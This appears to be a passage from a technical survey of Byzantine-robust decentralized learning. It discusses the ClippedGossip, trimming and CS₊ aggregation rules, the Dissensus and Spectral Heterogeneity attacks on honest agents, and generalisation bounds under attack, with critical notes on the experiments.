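- The runs used γ of at most 0.03 and δ_max of at least 0.05, so δ_max was always more than 1.6 times γ. The theorem for ClippedGossip requires it to be far below γ².
- The paper does not compare the fit with δ_max/γ, the order that the sharper analysis earlier in the report gives.
- If the weights on the two sides match, the set-up is symmetric around 100 and the honest average stays there. The error then consists entirely of disagreement that averaging has not yet removed.
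- The agents used the theoretical clipping radius, which is not available in practice.

He and colleagues ran training with eleven honest agents and up to three attackers, keeping γ fixed and ε at 1.5. ClippedGossip's accuracy dropped markedly as δ_max increased. For large δ_max, the model averaged over all agents did worse than the models averaged within each group, so the groups were converging to different models.

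Another test used a ring of five honest agents with the same kind of data. With two attackers connected to each agent, training with the trimmed mean or the geometric median sometimes succeeded. Connecting a third attacker to just one agent always made training with either rule fail, while ClippedGossip still worked. But these agents could also have learned the task alone, so ClippedGossip only had to prevent the attackers from doing harm.

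### Pushing along the weakest cut

Gaucher and colleagues explain why the Dissensus attack works and how to improve on it. Dissensus pushes in the direction that most increases the differences between neighbours after the next round. Later rounds remove some of these differences faster than others. The slowest to disappear is the Fiedler vector, the eigenvector for μ₂, which usually has opposite signs on the two parts of the network with the weakest connection between them. The Spectral Heterogeneity attack pushes entirely along this vector.

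For example, suppose there are two groups of three honest agents, with each agent linked to the rest of its group and to one agent in the other. The left group holds −4, −1 and −1, the right group holds 4, 1 and 1, and the links between the groups join −4 to 4 and each −1 to a 1. An agent at −1 has neighbours at −4, −1 and 1, which together pull it down. Dissensus therefore pushes it up, which helps to close the gap between the groups, the one that would last longest. Spectral Heterogeneity pushes all three agents on the left down and all three on the right up, which widens that gap. The attackers need to know the honest network and all honest models.

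If an attack is too strong, trimming removes the attackers' messages and the run looks like one without an attack. Gaucher and colleagues therefore search for the strength that causes the largest aggregation error at each honest agent.

They trained on MNIST with two cliques of 13 honest agents, where each agent had eight neighbours in the other clique, so that μ₂ = 16. The number b of Byzantine neighbours per honest agent ranged from 1 to 11, while the theorems cover much less:

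| Rule | Largest b with a guarantee |
|---|---|
| General limit for any algorithm | 7 |
| CS₊ | 3 |
| Trimming | 1 |
| ClippedGossip, theoretical radius | 1 |
| IOS, by the condition as Gaucher and colleagues translate it | 0 |

After 300 steps, Spectral Heterogeneity had damaged ClippedGossip, trimming and IOS more than Dissensus or ALIE had, while CS₊ held up well. The training results come from a single seed. Gaucher and colleagues also tested pure averaging on this network, with 100 rounds and six random seeds. They conclude that the theory ranks the rules correctly and that some, including trimming, fail before the general limit. The version of ClippedGossip in these tests uses a practical radius that no theorem covers.

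In the CIFAR-10 test, 16 honest agents formed two cliques with μ₂ = 12. The paper gives b as 1 in the text but as 3 in its table of settings. The difference matters because the guarantee for CS₊ covers b = 1 and b = 2 but not b = 3. Under the Dissensus and Spectral Heterogeneity attacks, changes in the training loss did not always show up in the test accuracy.

### From accuracy back to gradients

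The theorems bound the squared gradient norm, but the papers mostly report accuracy or loss, which affects how to interpret all these experiments. A model can misclassify half of the images at a point where the gradient is small. Similarly, the Dirichlet parameter ranks tasks by heterogeneity but does not give ζ², and nobody can compute the error floor that a theorem predicts for a task without values for ζ², σ² and L.

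Short runs are also a poor way to measure an error floor. The vanishing part of the bounds shrinks only as 1/√T, so a gap after 300 steps may be due to the floor or to slow progress. Telling them apart would require training until the gradient norm levels off, then repeating the run with a smaller step size.

The networks are too small to separate some of the competing bounds. With 3 attackers among 16 agents, MoNNA's floor for several averaging rounds, (f²/n)ζ², is only three times its one-round floor, (f/n)ζ², a gap that a difference in constants could hide. Testing the factor 1/γ would require larger networks in which γ varies while δ_max and ζ² stay the same, and an attack that moves the honest average.

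### Error on unseen data

The theorems on training can describe the loss on the agents' examples, but users care about new examples. The generalisation error is the expected loss on new data minus the loss on the training data. Adding it to the training error bounds how far the model is from the best possible one.

*Generalization Error Matters in Decentralized Learning Under Byzantine Attacks* (Ye and Ling, 2024) gives the first generalisation bounds for training under attack. The proof relies on stability, meaning that replacing one training example barely changes the final model, so the model cannot depend much on the particular examples it saw. Because attackers can react to the replaced example, the proof compares two training runs, one with each version of the data, and adds up the attackers' largest possible influence on both.

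Suppose each honest agent has Z examples and no stochastic gradient is longer than M. For strongly convex losses and long training, the bound is of order

(M²/μ) · ( 1/(|H|Z) + c_W|H| + χ√|H| ).

Here c_W is the contraction constant and χ² the mixing error. Only the first term shrinks with more data. For non-convex losses, the bound also grows in proportion to the number of training steps, so it becomes useless for long runs. Ye and Ling note that the generalisation error typically levels off in practice.

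M limits both σ² and ζ², so this bound cannot show how heterogeneity matters. *Generalization Error Analysis for Attack-Free and Byzantine-Resilient Decentralized Learning with Data Heterogeneity* (2025) drops the limit on gradients but covers only strongly convex losses. After about μ|H|Z steps, its bound is of order

(R² + σ² + ζ²)/(μ|H|Z) + (4c_W²|H| + χ²)(σ² + ζ²),

up to a logarithmic factor, where R is the distance from the starting model to the minimiser of the training loss. Heterogeneity appears twice. Its first contribution shrinks with more data, but its second does not and has the same form as the training floor of Wu and colleagues. The bound on the error for new data therefore has a floor of the same order as the bound for training.

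Both papers conclude that attackers cause a generalisation error that no amount of data can remove, because the attackers' messages act like corrupted examples. The bounds do not prove this, since they are upper bounds. If the number of parameters is fixed and the models stay in a bounded region, the training loss approaches the expected loss on new data uniformly over that region as Z grows. Attackers can still steer the agents to a bad model, but its training loss will be almost as high as its loss on new data, so the damage that remains as Z grows is a training error. This argument fails for networks with more parameters than examples, where attackers might steer training towards a model that fits only the training data.

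To simplify its results, the 2025 analysis also assumes that some model has zero expected loss. Without this assumption, the bound would contain another term proportional to the lowest achievable loss. If losses cannot be negative, the assumption means that all honest agents share a minimiser. Quadratic losses that meet the paper's other conditions also have equal curvature, so all honest agents would have the same loss function and ζ² could be zero.

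For an agent that trains alone, the same paper gives a bound of order (R² + σ²)/(μZ) + Φ, where R is now the distance to the agent's own minimiser and Φ bounds the difference between the expected loss on that agent's data and on everyone's. With cooperation, the bound has |H|Z in place of Z and the attackers' term in place of Φ. Cooperation is therefore most useful when agents have few examples and very different data, and unnecessary when they have plenty of similar data.

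The experiments agree with the bounds, with some reservations. They trained a regularised linear classifier on MNIST with ten agents, two of them Byzantine. The generalisation error was larger with attackers than without, grew as the agents' data became more different, and was much larger still for an agent training alone. In the most extreme setting, almost all images of a digit go to one agent. If the two attackers received their share of the images, as the description suggests, the honest agents would have almost no images of about two digits between them, on average. The test images include those digits, so part of the measured error would come from missing data rather than from the attack.

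Ye and Ling also trained a ResNet-18, a larger image classifier, on CIFAR-10 with evenly divided data. The generalisation error grew during training and was larger under attack. Sign reversal did the most damage. The trimmed mean and ClippedGossip had low accuracy from the start. No bound on the generalisation error under attack is known for non-convex losses without a limit on the gradients, and the 2025 paper lists this as an open problem.
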